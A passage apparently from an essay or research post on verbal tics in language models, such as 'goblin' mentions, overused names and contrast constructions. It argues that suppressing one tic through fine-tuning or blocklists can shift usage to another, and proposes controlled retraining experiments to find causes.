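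We learn very little about where a tic came from by removing it. Supervised fine-tuning on plain sentences would reduce corrective contrasts whether the model had learned them from advertising copy, annotators' example answers or a reward model. The success of fine-tuning therefore isn't evidence that earlier fine-tuning caused the tic, nor does DPO's failure in Italian suggest that preferences played no part.

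To test a suspected cause, a researcher has to remove it and retrain the model from an earlier stage. OpenAI's repair comes close, but it removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a later model without goblins wouldn't show which change had worked. A small open model would be enough for a cleaner test. Researchers could train four copies: one with both the reward and the recycled answers, one with only the reward, one with only the recycled answers, and one with neither. If the copy with only the recycled answers still wrote about goblins, the data alone would be enough to sustain the habit.

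### Whether another tic takes its place

Blocking a word can make the next most likely one more common. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara half the time, Lyra a quarter of the time and something else the rest of the time. If the sampler blocks only Elara and the other probabilities keep their proportions, Lyra will appear in half of the stories. A longer blocklist helps because it can include Lyra too. FTPO also makes several alternatives more likely at once, which should spread the probability more widely.

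The published results don't show how well this works. Antislop's suppression rates count only phrases on the banned list, and its measure of variety could stay the same if a new overused phrase replaced an old one. The researchers could check by running their search for overused phrases again on the trained model.

A tic rewarded for its effect may be even easier to replace with another. If a reward model favors playful creatures, a chatbot trained not to say "goblin" can still mention raccoons or pigeons. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* argues that corrective contrast works similarly, because several constructions can make a writer seem careful. When GPT-6 Sol revised the papers it had written from 2019 abstracts, its use of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Nobody had told the model to avoid either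 form, so this shift happened during ordinary revision, without suppression.

The evidence that models replace one contrast with another is weaker when individual sentences are compared. In their revisions, three Claude models removed a "rather than" from 158 sentences and put another contrast in its place in only 29 of them (about 18%). Most of the new "X, not Y" constructions from Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 appeared in newly written sentences. A model can therefore use one form more and another less without swapping them directly.

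Successive commercial models show something similar. Graphite found almost as many tells in Claude Opus 5.5 as in Opus 5, even though em dashes had nearly vanished. Anthropic probably changed many things between the two models, so removing the dashes may not have caused the new tells. A direct test would train one copy of a model to avoid "rather than" and another to avoid an equally common phrase that doesn't draw a contrast, such as "as well as". If other contrasts became more common only in the first copy, suppressing "rather than" would have caused the increase.
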